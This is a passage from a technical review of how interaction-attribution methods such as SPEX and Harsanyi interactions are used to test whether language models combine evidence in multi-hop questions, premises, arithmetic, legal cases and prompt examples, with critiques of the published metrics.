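| XLNet | 76.2 → 75.9 | 50.3 → 49.8 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 64.8 → 63.6 |
| DFGN | 71.7 → 73.3 | 44.5 → 48.3 | 27.2 → 25.0 | 64.0 → 61.6 |
| HGN | 73.3 → 70.9 | 47.0 → 41.1 | 26.3 → 29.8 | 59.0 → 58.1 |

HGN improved the most, by 3.5 points, but its normal accuracy fell. DFGN became more accurate and also more disconnected.

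Guo and colleagues report a much larger gain in identifying supporting paragraphs. The share of questions on which BERT's two partial outputs combined into exactly the right pair fell from 17.3% to 3.7%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could score 0% on this measure without connecting anything, by always naming the two paragraphs that look most relevant. With one supporting paragraph missing, it would name the other one and a distractor. Its combined outputs would then include both supporting paragraphs and one or two distractors, so they would never match exactly, and its F1 would be 67 to 80. After training, BERT's F1 was 67.5, so it may have learned only to name two paragraphs every time.

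### SPEX and ProxySPEX on HotpotQA and DROP

DiRe treats each paragraph as a unit, while SPEX and ProxySPEX can search for interactions among all the sentences or words in a long prompt. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to 100 HotpotQA questions, with sentences as features, and to 100 DROP questions, with words as features. They ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, at reduced numerical precision.

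The next table gives the average surrogate fit (R²) on HotpotQA. The middle columns show Faith-Banzhaf, an index that resembles Faith-Shap but weights all masked prompts equally. Kang and colleagues could compute it only for shorter texts. The single-sentence column uses the Banzhaf value, the first-order version of Faith-Banzhaf.

| Sentences in the prompt | Single sentences | Up to pairs | Up to triples | SPEX |
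|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 |

Interactions matter in the shortest prompts, where scores for single sentences explain less than half as much as SPEX does. In prompts of 16 to 63 sentences, fitting all pairs or triples worked slightly better than SPEX. SPEX's main advantage is that it still works when there are too many sets of sentences to list.

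The gap between single-sentence scores and SPEX shrinks to 0.10 in the longest prompts. The model may still depend on combinations of sentences there, because single-sentence scores can fit an output fairly well even when it depends entirely on a combination. Suppose the output is 1 if two particular sentences are both present and 0 otherwise. The best additive prediction is −0.25 with neither, 0.25 with one and 0.75 with both, which gives an R² of 0.67. If the output requires three sentences instead of two, the best additive R² is still 0.43. SPEX may also miss more interactions in longer prompts.

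If either of two sentences is enough, the best additive R² is again 0.67, so a large gap shows that the effects are not additive, but not whether the sentences complement or duplicate each other.

On DROP, SPEX's lead over LIME ranged from 0.29 for passages of 32 to 63 words to 0.05 for passages of 256 to 511 words. DROP questions usually require several numbers or events from one passage, so they test whether the model combines scattered details more than whether it connects separate documents. When each word is a feature, a single detail may span several features.

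In the HotpotQA prompts, each article appears under its title, but only the article's sentences are features. This format suggests that titles remain visible when the sentences are masked. If so, they can reveal the bridge entity. In the earlier question about the Congolese reserve, the title "Bonobo" would remain even with the whole article masked. Masking titles along with their articles would avoid this.

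### What happens when the important features are removed

Kang and colleagues also tested whether SPEX finds the features that matter most. For a chosen number *r*, they used the surrogate to pick the *r* features whose removal should change the output most, removed them, and measured the actual change relative to the original output. On HotpotQA and DROP prompts with 32 to 63 features, removing the features SPEX chose changed the output more than removing those chosen by any other method tested. On longer prompts, SPEX did better than the methods that score features one at a time.

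Butler and colleagues obtained a less favourable result for SPEX, apparently because they allowed it fewer model calls. They used 50 HotpotQA prompts of 64 to 128 sentences and 50 DROP passages of 256 to 512 words. In their main text, they say they used Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but in their appendix they name the same 3-billion-parameter model that Kang and colleagues used.

Each method could use 8*n* log₂ *n* masked prompts for *n* features, or about 5,300 for 100 sentences. SPEX normally needs about 31,500. With the smaller budget, SPEX did no better at this removal task than a linear surrogate with one score per feature. ProxySPEX did better than the linear surrogate on both datasets and also fitted the outputs better. ProxySPEX is therefore more practical for long multi-passage prompts, as long as its fit on fresh masks is adequate.

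As with Group Ablation, a large change after removal is evidence that the features are influential, but not that the model combined them.

### What agreement with labelled sentences measures

HotpotQA also has labels for the individual sentences that support each answer. Kang and colleagues used them to check whether the interactions found by SPEX involve the right evidence. Let *L* be the set of labelled sentences and *S*₁, *S*₂, … the interactions in order of importance. The agreement score is

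(1/*r*) · Σ |*S*ᵢ ∩ *L*| / |*S*ᵢ|, summed over the top *r* interactions.

With *r* set to 10, SPEX scored higher than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf at every number of masked prompts tested, and it came close to its best score with relatively few.

For each interaction, the formula calculates the share of its sentences that people had labelled. An "interaction" that consists of a single labelled sentence therefore gets the full score of 1, as does a pair of labelled sentences. A model that uses two labelled sentences A and B separately could have {A} and {B} as its top two entries, for an average of 1. A model that combines them might have {A, B} and {A, B, D}, where D is an unlabelled sentence that gives useful background. Its average would be lower, at (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

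The highest possible score also depends on the number of labelled sentences. With two, only three sets lie entirely within *L*: {A}, {B} and {A, B}. The other seven of the top ten must each include an unlabelled sentence, so they can score at most 2/3 each. The maximum is (3 + 7 · 2/3)/10 ≈ 0.77. With three labelled sentences, it is about 0.9.

The labels are also imperfect. Trivedi and colleagues found HotpotQA's sentence labels too noisy for building their harder questions, so they used the paragraph labels instead. The agreement score is reasonable evidence that SPEX finds relevant text, but not that the model uses that text jointly.

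A more direct measure would add up only the interactions that connect the two supporting paragraphs. Each run in the four-run formula above equals the sum of the Harsanyi interactions among the sentences still present. Removing the first paragraph deletes every interaction that includes one of its sentences, and removing the second does the same for that paragraph. After the subtractions, what remains is

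Σ *I*(*S*), summed over every set *S* with at least one sentence from each supporting paragraph.

The paragraph-level joint effect is therefore the sum of all sentence-level interactions that include sentences from both paragraphs. One could estimate it from a SPEX list without running the model again. But with an R² around 0.6, it would be safer to measure the four outputs directly, which takes only one nearly complete prompt each.

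One example in the SPEX paper is much stronger evidence than the average score. In a HotpotQA prompt with 128 sentences, people had labelled three as necessary, and SPEX ranked exactly those three as the most important third-order interaction. Chance is a very unlikely explanation because there are 341,376 possible sets of three, and the effects of single sentences cannot produce this result. However, this is one illustrative case, and a high rank alone does not show whether the interaction is positive. A proper test would report how often the complete labelled set has a large positive interaction.

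The value function is also computed for the model's original answer, whether or not it is correct, so when the model is wrong, the interactions explain the wrong answer. This helps find the cause of an error, but it changes what agreement with the labels means. A wrong answer that depends on all the labelled sentences may come from a failed attempt to combine them, while one that depends on a distractor suggests a misleading cue. Averaging over right and wrong answers mixes these cases. An experimenter could analyse right and wrong answers separately, or measure the log-odds of the correct answer throughout, as in the comparison with DiRe.

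### Complementary and redundant passages

The sign of the joint effect is especially useful when a system retrieves several passages from a collection and places them in the prompt, because some passages complement each other and others repeat the same fact. Shapley values for single passages cannot distinguish these cases. If two passages together raise the log-odds of an answer from −4 to 3, each has a Shapley value of 3.5, whether the model needs both or either one is enough.

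Only the joint effect, +7 in the first case and −7 in the second, shows whether a system could drop one of the passages without losing the answer. The negative average in Jain and Vedam's deletion experiment suggests that the passages in HotpotQA are partly redundant.

Redundancy can also come from the distractors. Trivedi and colleagues had people check whether a randomly chosen distractor could replace one of the supporting paragraphs, and it could for 2 of 115 questions. One of these questions was which genre of music two singers had in common, and the distractor, a paragraph about a song by one of them, also gave the genre.

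They describe such substitutes as very rare, but each question has eight distractors. If each distractor has a 1.7% chance of being a substitute, about 13% of questions have at least one (1 − 0.983⁸). This is a rough estimate from only two cases. If a test removes the supporting paragraphs but leaves the distractors in place, a substitute acts like a repeated premise and makes the joint effect too small. SPEX avoids this problem because it treats every sentence, including any substitute, as a feature that can be masked.

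### Questions answered from memory

Many multi-hop questions come without any passages, so there is no evidence to remove from the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses questions for which the model was unlikely to have learned a shortcut. One type of question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year a certain person was born. A model could answer without working out the year if its training text often mentioned that person and that country together.

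The experimenters searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and discarded every question whose subject and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their known names. They used these collections as a substitute because the companies behind most leading models do not publish their training data. They also checked for the same pairs on the whole web with Google Search, and the good results on certain types of question held up.

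The filter removes direct associations, but a model might also guess a common answer from the wording. To catch this, Yang, Kassner and colleagues asked shortened versions of each question, for example with "the person" in place of the name. If a model answered both the full question and a shortened version correctly, they excluded that question for that model. They also excluded cases where the model wrote out the intermediate answer or listed several candidates, and counted only questions where the model knew both separate facts.

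The remaining accuracy was low overall but varied enormously with the type of bridge entity:

| Model | All bridge types | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall figure mainly reflects questions with a year as the bridge, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232 in the set. Only 166 have a country as the bridge, so the high scores for countries come from a small sample. They are still good evidence that models can combine two stored facts without writing down the first. Yang, Kassner and colleagues suggest that facts about countries appear together more often in training data. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it correctly answered 92.8% of the questions for which it could give both facts separately, so its main difficulty was combining the facts without writing out the steps.

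These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do considerably better, but the effect of the filtering is likely to last longer. Average accuracy was about three times as high on a comparison set with almost the same mix of question types but no protection against shortcuts. In an earlier set of questions about celebrities, 85% of the subject–answer pairs appeared together in at least one document of a single public training collection.

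Further evidence comes from OLMo 7B, a small open model. Its complete training data is available, so the experimenters could confirm that it had never seen the subject and answer of a question together. In 12 of the 13 cases where it answered a two-hop question correctly at some point in training, it had learned the two separate facts first. This is the order one would expect if it was combining the facts, though 13 cases is a small sample.

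### Masking the words of the question

A memory question has no passages, but its own words can serve as features. In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) divided such questions into a subject and two relations. In a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, the subject is the Eiffel Tower, the first relation leads to the country and the second to its capital. They masked these parts and, if the model could still give the answer, classified the question as a shortcut for that model.

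Across eight models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters, they classified 35% to 47% of the questions as shortcuts and only 6% to 10% as silent two-step reasoning. About half fit neither group. A question counted as two-step reasoning only if it had a single answer, it showed no sign of a shortcut, and the model named the bridge entity when it wrote out its reasoning. The last condition is indirect evidence, because a model that can write down the bridge entity may not use it when it answers immediately.

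Yang, Sun and colleagues therefore also examined the models' internal representations. In the questions they had classified as two-step reasoning, the representation of the subject contained information about the bridge entity in the middle layers. This information was largely absent in the shortcut questions. A measure derived from this difference separated the two groups with about 90% accuracy. This supports the classification, but it does not show how the models processed the half of the questions that belonged to neither group.

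Both studies detect shortcuts by whether the model's answers are right or wrong, which discards useful information. Suppose a model gives "United States" a probability of 0.01 when the whole question about the Olympics is masked, 0.40 when only the person's name is masked, and 0.90 with the full question. If it gives another country 0.45 when only the name is masked, its answer is wrong and the question passes the filter. But the log-odds of "United States" rise from −4.6 with the whole question masked to −0.4 with only the name masked and 2.2 with the full question. The wording without the name accounts for more than 60% of the increase.

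Masking the subject and the two relations in all eight combinations would measure how much the model relies on each part of a question, alone and together. A high value for the second relation alone would suggest a guess from the wording, and a high value for the subject alone would suggest a direct association between the subject and the answer. A large joint effect of all three parts would mean the model needs the complete question.

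The combination of the subject and the second relation is harder to interpret. The model may answer "Paris" from "the capital" and "the Eiffel Tower" alone, either because it has learned that pair of cues or because it correctly fills in the missing relation. Replacing a relation is more informative than deleting it. If a person was born in one country and studied in another, changing "was born" to "studied" in a question about the national anthem should change the answer. The experimenter would first have to confirm that the model knows both countries and both anthems.

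Even a large three-way effect would not prove that the model used the bridge entity, since it could have memorised the whole question with its answer. Filtering out pairs that occur together in training text makes this much less likely, and masking shows which words the remaining answers depend on. Using both methods on the same questions would be a much stronger test than using either alone.

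## Short prompts: premises, arithmetic and legal judgments

Short prompts make it practical to examine interactions one by one. With ten words or phrases as features, an experimenter can run all 1,024 masked versions of the prompt and compare each interaction with what the question logically requires. Researchers have analyzed everyday premises, arithmetic questions and criminal cases this way, and have applied SPEX to a slightly longer puzzle.

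### What a premise changes

Lou and colleagues wrote ten prompts, each with a premise and a question. In one prompt, the premise is "Caren works as a teacher" and the question is "Emily is the colleague of Caren. Emily works as a". The features are ten words from the question. Lou and colleagues calculated the interactions among these words twice, once with the full premise and once without any of it.

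The results might depend on the wording, so they also wrote nine variants of each prompt that should require the same reasoning. Typically, two variants add irrelevant background, two paraphrase the premise and five change a name. They then divided every interaction into three parts:

- **Memory effect:** *I*_q(*S*), the interaction in the question without the premise.
- **Reasoning effect:** *Ī*(*S*) − *I*_q(*S*), where *Ī*(*S*) is the average interaction over the ten versions with the premise.
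- **Chaotic effect:** *I*_o(*S*) − *Ī*(*S*), where *I*_o(*S*) is the interaction in the original prompt.

The three parts add up to *I*_o(*S*). The reasoning share is the sum of the absolute values of the reasoning effects, divided by the same sum for all three kinds of effect. The table gives the average shares with standard deviations, and the memory column is the remainder.

| Model | Year | Memory | Chaotic | Reasoning |
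|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 2022 | 53.5% | 7.4% ± 3.7 | 39.1% ± 7.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 2023 | 49.6% | 7.6% ± 2.7 | 42.8% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2023 | 47.0% | 7.8% ± 4.0 | 45.2% ± 7.1 |

The reasoning share rises with the models' general ability, but this is weak evidence of a trend because there were only ten prompts and the gap between OPT-1.3B and GPT-3.5-Turbo is smaller than either model's standard deviation. The figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo is also the least reliable, because the method of masking words requires access that outsiders lack for a closed model, and the paper does not explain how it got around this.

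The low chaotic share is more informative. It means the interactions in the original prompt were close to the average over all ten versions, so they did not depend much on one wording.

### The premise as one more feature

For plain Harsanyi interactions, Lou and colleagues' comparison is an ordinary joint effect in a different form. Let *P* be the whole premise and *S* a set of question words. With the premise in place, the interaction of *S* is

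*I*_with(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) · *v*(*T* and *P*), summed over every subset *T* of *S*.

Without the premise, it is

*I*_without(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) · *v*(*T*), summed over the same subsets.

Now treat *P* as an extra feature and calculate the interaction of *S* and *P* together. The sum has twice as many terms. Those that include *P* keep the signs they had in *I*_with(*S*), because the full set and the subset have each gained one member. Those that lack *P* have one more member missing, so their signs are the opposite of those in *I*_without(*S*). Therefore

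*I*(*S* and *P*) = *I*_with(*S*) − *I*_without(*S*).

The change that a premise causes in an interaction is the interaction that includes the premise as a feature. (This assumes that removing the premise and masking it give the same output.)

Suppose the log-odds of "teacher" are −5 with neither the premise nor the sentence about Emily's colleague, −2 with only the premise, −4.5 with only the sentence and 3 with both. The sentence raises the log-odds by 5 when the premise is present and by 0.5 when it is absent, a difference of 4.5. The four-run formula gives the same result: 3 + 2 + 4.5 − 5 = 4.5.

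The published shares follow this rule only approximately, because Lou and colleagues split the value function into fitted AND and OR parts. When the value function is not split, the derivation gives OR interactions the same size as Harsanyi interactions but the opposite sign. For example, the two sentences that each named the festival's country had a Harsanyi interaction of −6 and an OR interaction of +6.

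### What the reasoning share counts as reasoning

The derivation helps identify which shortcuts the reasoning share would detect. Suppose a model copies the occupation from the premise regardless of the question. The premise then adds the same amount to every masked version of the question, so its interactions with the question words are all zero. Only the premise's own effect remains, and the reasoning share excludes it, so this shortcut doesn't count as reasoning.

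A slightly more selective shortcut does count toward the share. If a model copies an occupation whenever it reads "works as a", the premise interacts with those words, even though "colleague" and "Caren" have no influence. The share doesn't distinguish this model from one that uses the relation between the two women. It would be more useful to report separately the interactions between the premise and the words stating the relation.

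A model could plausibly answer by copying, because the answer or a form of it already appears in the text of eight of the ten prompts. Only two prompts need a calculation. One asks in which month a one-month holiday starting in June ends, and the other asks on which day a three-day journey starting on Friday ends.

Some of the variants could show whether a model is copying. One adds that Tom works as a doctor, so a model that copies any occupation in the prompt should split its probability between "teacher" and "doctor". At least seven of the ten prompts have a variant with a competing detail like this. Lou and colleagues average these variants with the rest, so the paper doesn't show how the models did on them. Reporting their log-odds separately would require no extra runs.

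A reasoning share of 45% also does not mean that 45% of the answer's score comes from reasoning, because the formula counts the removal of a memory effect as a reasoning effect. Suppose an interaction has a value of 2 without the premise and disappears when the premise is added. The formula records a memory effect of 2 and a reasoning effect of −2, for a reasoning share of 50%, although the interaction is zero in the full prompt. This matters because Lou and colleagues found that the premise mainly removed memory effects, especially those that involve many words.

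The low chaotic share is evidence against averaging as a partial explanation for this removal. Irregularities in individual prompts partly cancel in an average of ten, while the memory effects come from a single prompt. If this cancellation explained part of the removal, the original prompt would differ a lot from the average, and the chaotic share would probably be higher.

The more serious gap is that the experiment has no control sentence. All ten versions contain the premise, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of this premise from the effect of having any sentence before the question. Replacing "Caren works as a teacher" with "Caren likes singing" would show how much the interactions change when the sentence doesn't help answer the question.

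### Operands and operators inside the model

In arithmetic, it is clearer which parts of a prompt should interact. In *Interpreting Arithmetic Reasoning in Large Language Models using Game-Theoretic Interactions*, Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sorted interactions by whether they involve operands (the numbers), operators (the operations), both, or only background words. They then followed each type through the model's layers, the successive stages that turn the prompt into a prediction.

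Each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, or vector. In the slides for the paper, Wen (2025) defines the value function for layer *l* as the cosine similarity between the vectors for the masked and the full prompt:

*v*_l(*T*) = *f*_l(*T*) · *f*_l(*N*) / ( |*f*_l(*T*)| · |*f*_l(*N*)| ),

where *f*_l(*T*) is the vector when only the features in *T* are visible, and *N* is the full set. The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The Harsanyi formula then gives the interactions for each layer.

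The experiments tested seven language models on questions built from six one-operator templates and 29 two-operator templates. For one-operator questions, Wen and colleagues attribute the ability to solve them to operand–operator interactions and high-order interactions. Models that were weak at these questions had relatively more background interactions. For two-operator questions, they emphasise interactions among the operators and among the operands. They also use interactions to explain why LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, produces task-specific skills.

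The contrast between strong and weak models is plausible, since a model that responds mainly to phrases like "what is the" is unlikely to calculate well. But similarity to the full prompt is an indirect measure of calculation, because the full prompt always scores 1, whether the model then answers correctly or not. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) includes a model that answered 0.9% of three-operand questions correctly before fine-tuning and 39.7% afterwards. The similarity analysis could be applied to both versions, and the full prompt would score 1 for each.

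Cosine similarity can also create interactions when a layer only adds vectors. Suppose the layer adds a vector for each of two numbers to a background vector. All three vectors are at right angles, and the number vectors have length 1 and the background vector 0.5. The similarity to the output with both numbers present is 0.333 with neither number, 0.745 with either one and 1 with both. The joint effect is therefore 1 − 0.745 − 0.745 + 0.333 ≈ −0.16.

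Even a real operand–operator interaction doesn't show how a model calculates. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced most of the models' basic arithmetic to a small part of the network, where the important units implement many simple heuristics. A heuristic that responds when the problem is a subtraction and the first number is large would produce an operand–operator interaction, but so would a general procedure for subtraction.

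In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann read off the answer a model would give at each layer. The models recognised arithmetic tasks early, but the correct result appeared only in the final layers. An interaction between a number and an operator in an early layer may therefore reflect recognition of the task rather than calculation of the result.

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports intermediate results inside Llama 3.2-3B for expressions with two operators. It also finds that swapping parts of the operators' embeddings changes which operation takes precedence. This is stronger evidence about how a model uses operators than a similarity score, because it shows the effect of an intervention.

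Wen and colleagues compared models and stages of training, and their findings do not predict how an answer changes with the prompt. The templates in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* suggest a simple test. "What is the product of 9 minus 4 and 2?" has the answer 10, while "What is the difference between 9 and the product of 4 and 2?" has the answer 1. Both questions use the same numbers and operations in different arrangements. If the value function is the log-odds of "10", the interactions of a model that uses the arrangement should favour "10" only in the first question.

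### Which phrases should affect a verdict

In legal cases, people can judge in advance which facts should matter. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* compares a model's interactions with such judgments. Two senior legal experts chose ten phrases in each case, and a group of 16 experts and volunteers voted on whether each phrase was relevant to the charge, irrelevant, or forbidden. Forbidden phrases usually describe what someone else did.

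In the earlier example, where Andy and Bob both attack Charlie, the relevant phrases for judging Andy are "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured". "Morning" and "had an argument" are irrelevant. The forbidden phrases are "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring" and "death", which concern Bob. At least 13 of the 16 annotators agreed on the label for every phrase.

An AND interaction counts as reliable if it contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. The effect of an OR interaction is shared equally among its phrases, and the part that goes to relevant phrases counts as reliable. The reliability ratio is

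(total size of reliable effects) / (total size of all sizeable effects),

with the signs ignored in both totals.

The researchers tested two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and two legal ones, SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. They randomly selected 100 cases for each task from five datasets. They conclude that over half of the interactions were unreasonable or incorrect as grounds for the judgment, even when the judgment was right.

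The ratio varied a lot between the cases described in detail. In Andy's case, it was 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. In another case, where Andy punched a man into a coma and the prompt had added words about anger and dissatisfaction, it was about 77% for both models. In six further cases about emotional words or other people's actions, it ranged from 32% to 87%.

The study also reports that the models mostly used interactions among only a few phrases, and takes this as a challenge to the idea that language models can carry out long chains of reasoning. That conclusion does not follow, because the researchers chose simple cases in which one or two phrases may well determine the charge. Their prompts also ended with "The specific charge is", so the models had to name the charge without writing out any reasoning.

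### How much the reliability ratio depends on its definition

The ratio ignores signs, so it can make effects that cancel each other look important. The study lists six of SaulLM's interactions in Andy's case. Three involve only relevant phrases and contribute 0.47, 0.33 and 0.10 to the score for "Assault". The other three come from forbidden phrases and contribute −1.04 ("death"), 0.93 ("with a shovel") and 0.19 ("injuring"). For these six, the ratio is 29% (0.90/3.06). With signs included, the relevant phrases account for 92% of the net effect (0.90/0.98), because the forbidden effects add up to only 0.08.

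Such cancellation is common. The study measures it as the percentage of the total effect size that disappears when the effects are added with their signs. AND and OR effects are summed separately.

| Cases | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | BAI-Law-13B | SaulLM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 (Chinese) | 78% | 82% | 63% | – |
| LeCaRD (Chinese) | 79% | 66% | 85% | – |
| LEVEN (Chinese) | 78% | 78% | 84% | – |
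| LegalBench (English) | 75% | 83% | – | 77% |
| LexGLUE (English) | 98% | 96% | – | 30% |

Effects that cancel in this prompt can still matter, because if the text left out Charlie's death, the −1.04 for "death" would disappear and the balance would change. The ratio is therefore a reasonable sign that irrelevant facts could alter a judgment, but a poor estimate of how much they did. Comparing the full prompt with a version that masks all four forbidden phrases would give the net effect of Bob's actions, and both versions are already among the 1,024 runs.

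Weak interactions can affect the ratio too, since there are so many of them. In the case of the punch, SaulLM's 50 strongest interactions averaged 0.078 in size and totaled about 3.9. The other 1,998 averaged only 0.005 but totaled about 10. The ratio therefore depends on the threshold for calling an interaction sizeable.

A single relevant phrase is enough to make an AND interaction reliable, however many irrelevant ones it contains. In a robbery case, the interaction of the victim's occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" counted as reliable because "belongings" is relevant. Yet the researchers cite this same interaction as evidence of bias about occupations. But a single forbidden phrase makes an interaction unreliable, even if the model uses it to keep Andy's actions apart from Bob's.

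The ratio therefore depends on how many phrases have each label. The next table shows what the ratio would be if a model ignored the labels and gave every AND interaction of the same order equal strength. The last two columns show the measured ratios, with ranges where the researchers varied the victim's occupation.

| Case | Relevant / irrelevant / forbidden phrases | Single phrases | Pairs | Triples | SaulLM | BAI-Law |
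|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punch | 4 / 6 / 0 | 40% | 67% | 83% | 77% | 77% |
| Axe and shovel | 4 / 2 / 4 | 40% | 31% | 17% | 42% | 45% |
| Robbery | 3 / 7 / 0 | 30% | 53% | 71% | 81–84% | 79–87% |

The punch case has no forbidden phrases, so most pairs count as reliable whatever the model does. This probably explains much of its advantage over the axe case. The measured ratios are all above the baseline for pairs, which suggests that the models somewhat favored relevant phrases, but in the axe case they are barely above the baseline for single phrases of equal strength. "Over half unreliable" is hard to interpret without such a baseline, especially as the researchers deliberately added irrelevant phrases to some of their cases.

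The design also doesn't test whether the model connects each action with the right person, because the names Andy and Bob are not among the ten features in the axe case. Asking the model what crime Bob committed would test this directly. A model that distinguishes the two men should give a different answer for Bob than for Andy, even if "with a shovel" somewhat influences its judgment of Andy.

### Predictions checked by changing the prompt

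An interaction is more convincing if it correctly predicts what happens when someone rewrites the prompt in ordinary words. Lou and colleagues tried this once, with a prompt that says Peter is a pianist and Emily is his apprentice, and ends with "Emily plays the". The interaction between "Emily" and "plays" strongly favoured "piano", and 76% of the interaction was a memory effect. They inferred that the model had learned to associate these words with the piano, regardless of the premise. When they replaced "Emily" with "Joshua Bell", a famous violinist, the model answered "violin".

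This confirms that a name can override the premise, but it is weak evidence of a link between Emily and the piano. The new name has a strong association of its own, so the answer might have changed even if "Emily" had no effect. A better test would use another ordinary name and check whether the log-odds of "piano" fall by roughly the size of the memory effect. Lou and colleagues' variants do not provide this test, because the five that change a name all change Peter's.

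The legal study is a more relevant check. In the robbery case, the victim is a judge. The victim's occupation should not affect the charge, but the interaction for "a judge" alone added 0.19 to SaulLM's score for "Robbery". The model still answered "Robbery" when the victim was a lawyer or a policeman, but answered "Not mentioned" when the victim was a programmer or a volunteer. For the volunteer, the three-phrase interaction that includes the occupation fell from 0.22 to 0.06.

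This is good evidence that an irrelevant phrase affected the answer, as the interaction analysis had suggested. The evidence that these particular interactions caused the change is weaker, because effects this small could reverse an answer only if the model scored the two answers almost equally. The reliability ratio stayed at about 81% to 84%, so it did not signal that the answer would change. In another case, changing a lawyer to a programmer changed the answer from "Larceny" to "Theft", mainly a difference in wording.

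Kang and colleagues used SPEX to look for the cause of a wrong answer. They altered the trolley problem, a moral puzzle in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people. In their version, the trolley is already heading away from the people, and pulling the lever might strain the reader's muscles. GPT-4o mini had to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever" true or false, and it wrongly chose "False" 92.1% of the time.

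Shapley values for single words showed that the two mentions of "trolley" pushed the model away from "True" the most. SPEX also found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both mentions of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle, responding to the familiar version and overlooking the change.

That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on a reworded prompt. Replacing "trolley" with "shopping cart" would be an obvious start, but the single-word scores already point to that word. Keeping both mentions of "trolley" and rewording "pulling" or "lever" in the description would reveal more. The four-word interaction needs all four words, so it should disappear, and "True" should become more likely. If the 92.1% is the model's probability for "False", the log-odds of "True" are about −2.5, and the rewording would have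 to raise them by more than 2.5 to make "True" the more likely answer.

The models in these experiments are also old. The legal models and their general counterparts date from 2023 to early 2025, and the version of GPT-4o mini is from July 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated any of the four analyses on newer models. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* applied the AND–OR method to other models in 2026, but it tested whether interactions recur, not whether they are appropriate. Current models would probably answer most of these prompts correctly, but correct answers would not show which words they depend on.

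## Solved examples placed in the prompt

Demonstrations are solved examples, such as a film review followed by "positive". They illustrate a rule and usually contain no facts about the question being asked. A model uses them properly if it infers the rule and applies it to the new case.

Shortcuts can lead to the same answer as reasoning. A model may copy the label of the example that looks most like the question, or choose the label that appears most often or last. It may also learn only the answer format from the examples, such as a choice between two words, and rely on its training for the rest.

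### Two examples that identify a rule together

Suppose each example gives two numbers and a result, and the question asks for the result of 5 and 3. Five rules are possible: addition (8), multiplication (15), raising the first number to the power of the second (125), subtraction (2) and taking the larger number (5). The prompt has two examples:

- "2, 2 → 4" fits addition, multiplication and powers.
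- "3, 0 → 3" fits addition, subtraction and the larger number.

Only addition fits both examples. An idealised learner could give each rule a weight of 1 if it fits every visible example and 0.01 otherwise, then assign each answer a probability proportional to its rule's weight. The probability of "8" would be 0.20 with no examples, 0.33 with either one and 0.96 with both.

In a redundant pair, such as "7, 2 → 9" and "4, 6 → 10", each example on its own rules out everything but addition. The table gives the log-odds of "8" for both pairs.

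| Pair | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Joint effect | Shapley value of each example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Redundant | −1.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | −4.6 | 2.3 |

The redundant pair has a negative joint effect, like a repeated premise, but this depends on how the learner counts evidence. If every contradiction divided a rule's weight by another 100, the log-odds with both examples would be 7.8 and the joint effect would be 0. Examples that teach the same thing therefore have a negative joint effect only if the model gains less from the second than from the first.

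The complementary pair no longer has a joint effect when "8" is compared with a single rival. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "8" and "15" is 0 without examples, 0 with the first, 4.6 with the second and 4.6 with both, so the joint effect is 0. It is also 0 for every other rival. This pattern was a warning about the log-odds scale in the earlier example with Sweden and its neighbours, but here it is the expected result of inferring a rule by elimination, because each example removes different rivals and only the two together leave a single rule.

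*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested real models with prompts containing two, four or eight examples, drawn either from a pool that fitted several rules or from one that pointed to a single rule. Accuracy was higher with the second pool, and the gap generally grew with more examples. A model that eliminates rules that don't fit the examples would produce this pattern, since further ambiguous examples may still fit the same competing rules. However, accuracy alone does not show which examples the model used together.

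### Choosing features

Whole demonstrations are the simplest features, and eight of them need only 256 runs. To find out what the model uses within each one, the experimenter can mask inputs and labels separately and treat the question as another feature. Four demonstrations then give nine features and 512 runs. The hypotheses predict different interactions:

| How the model answers | Between whole demonstrations | Among inputs, labels and question |
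|---|---|---|
| Infers a rule from several examples | Positive if only the combination identifies the rule | Inputs and labels of several examples interact with the question |
| Copies the label of the most similar example | Small, or negative if two similar examples share a label | One example's input and label interact with the question |
| Follows the majority label | Near zero if each label adds a vote | Labels have an effect without the inputs or the question |
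| Follows the most recent label | Negative between the last two if they share a label | The same, but mainly for the last label |
| Uses only the format | Negative, because one example is enough | Which input goes with which label makes no difference |

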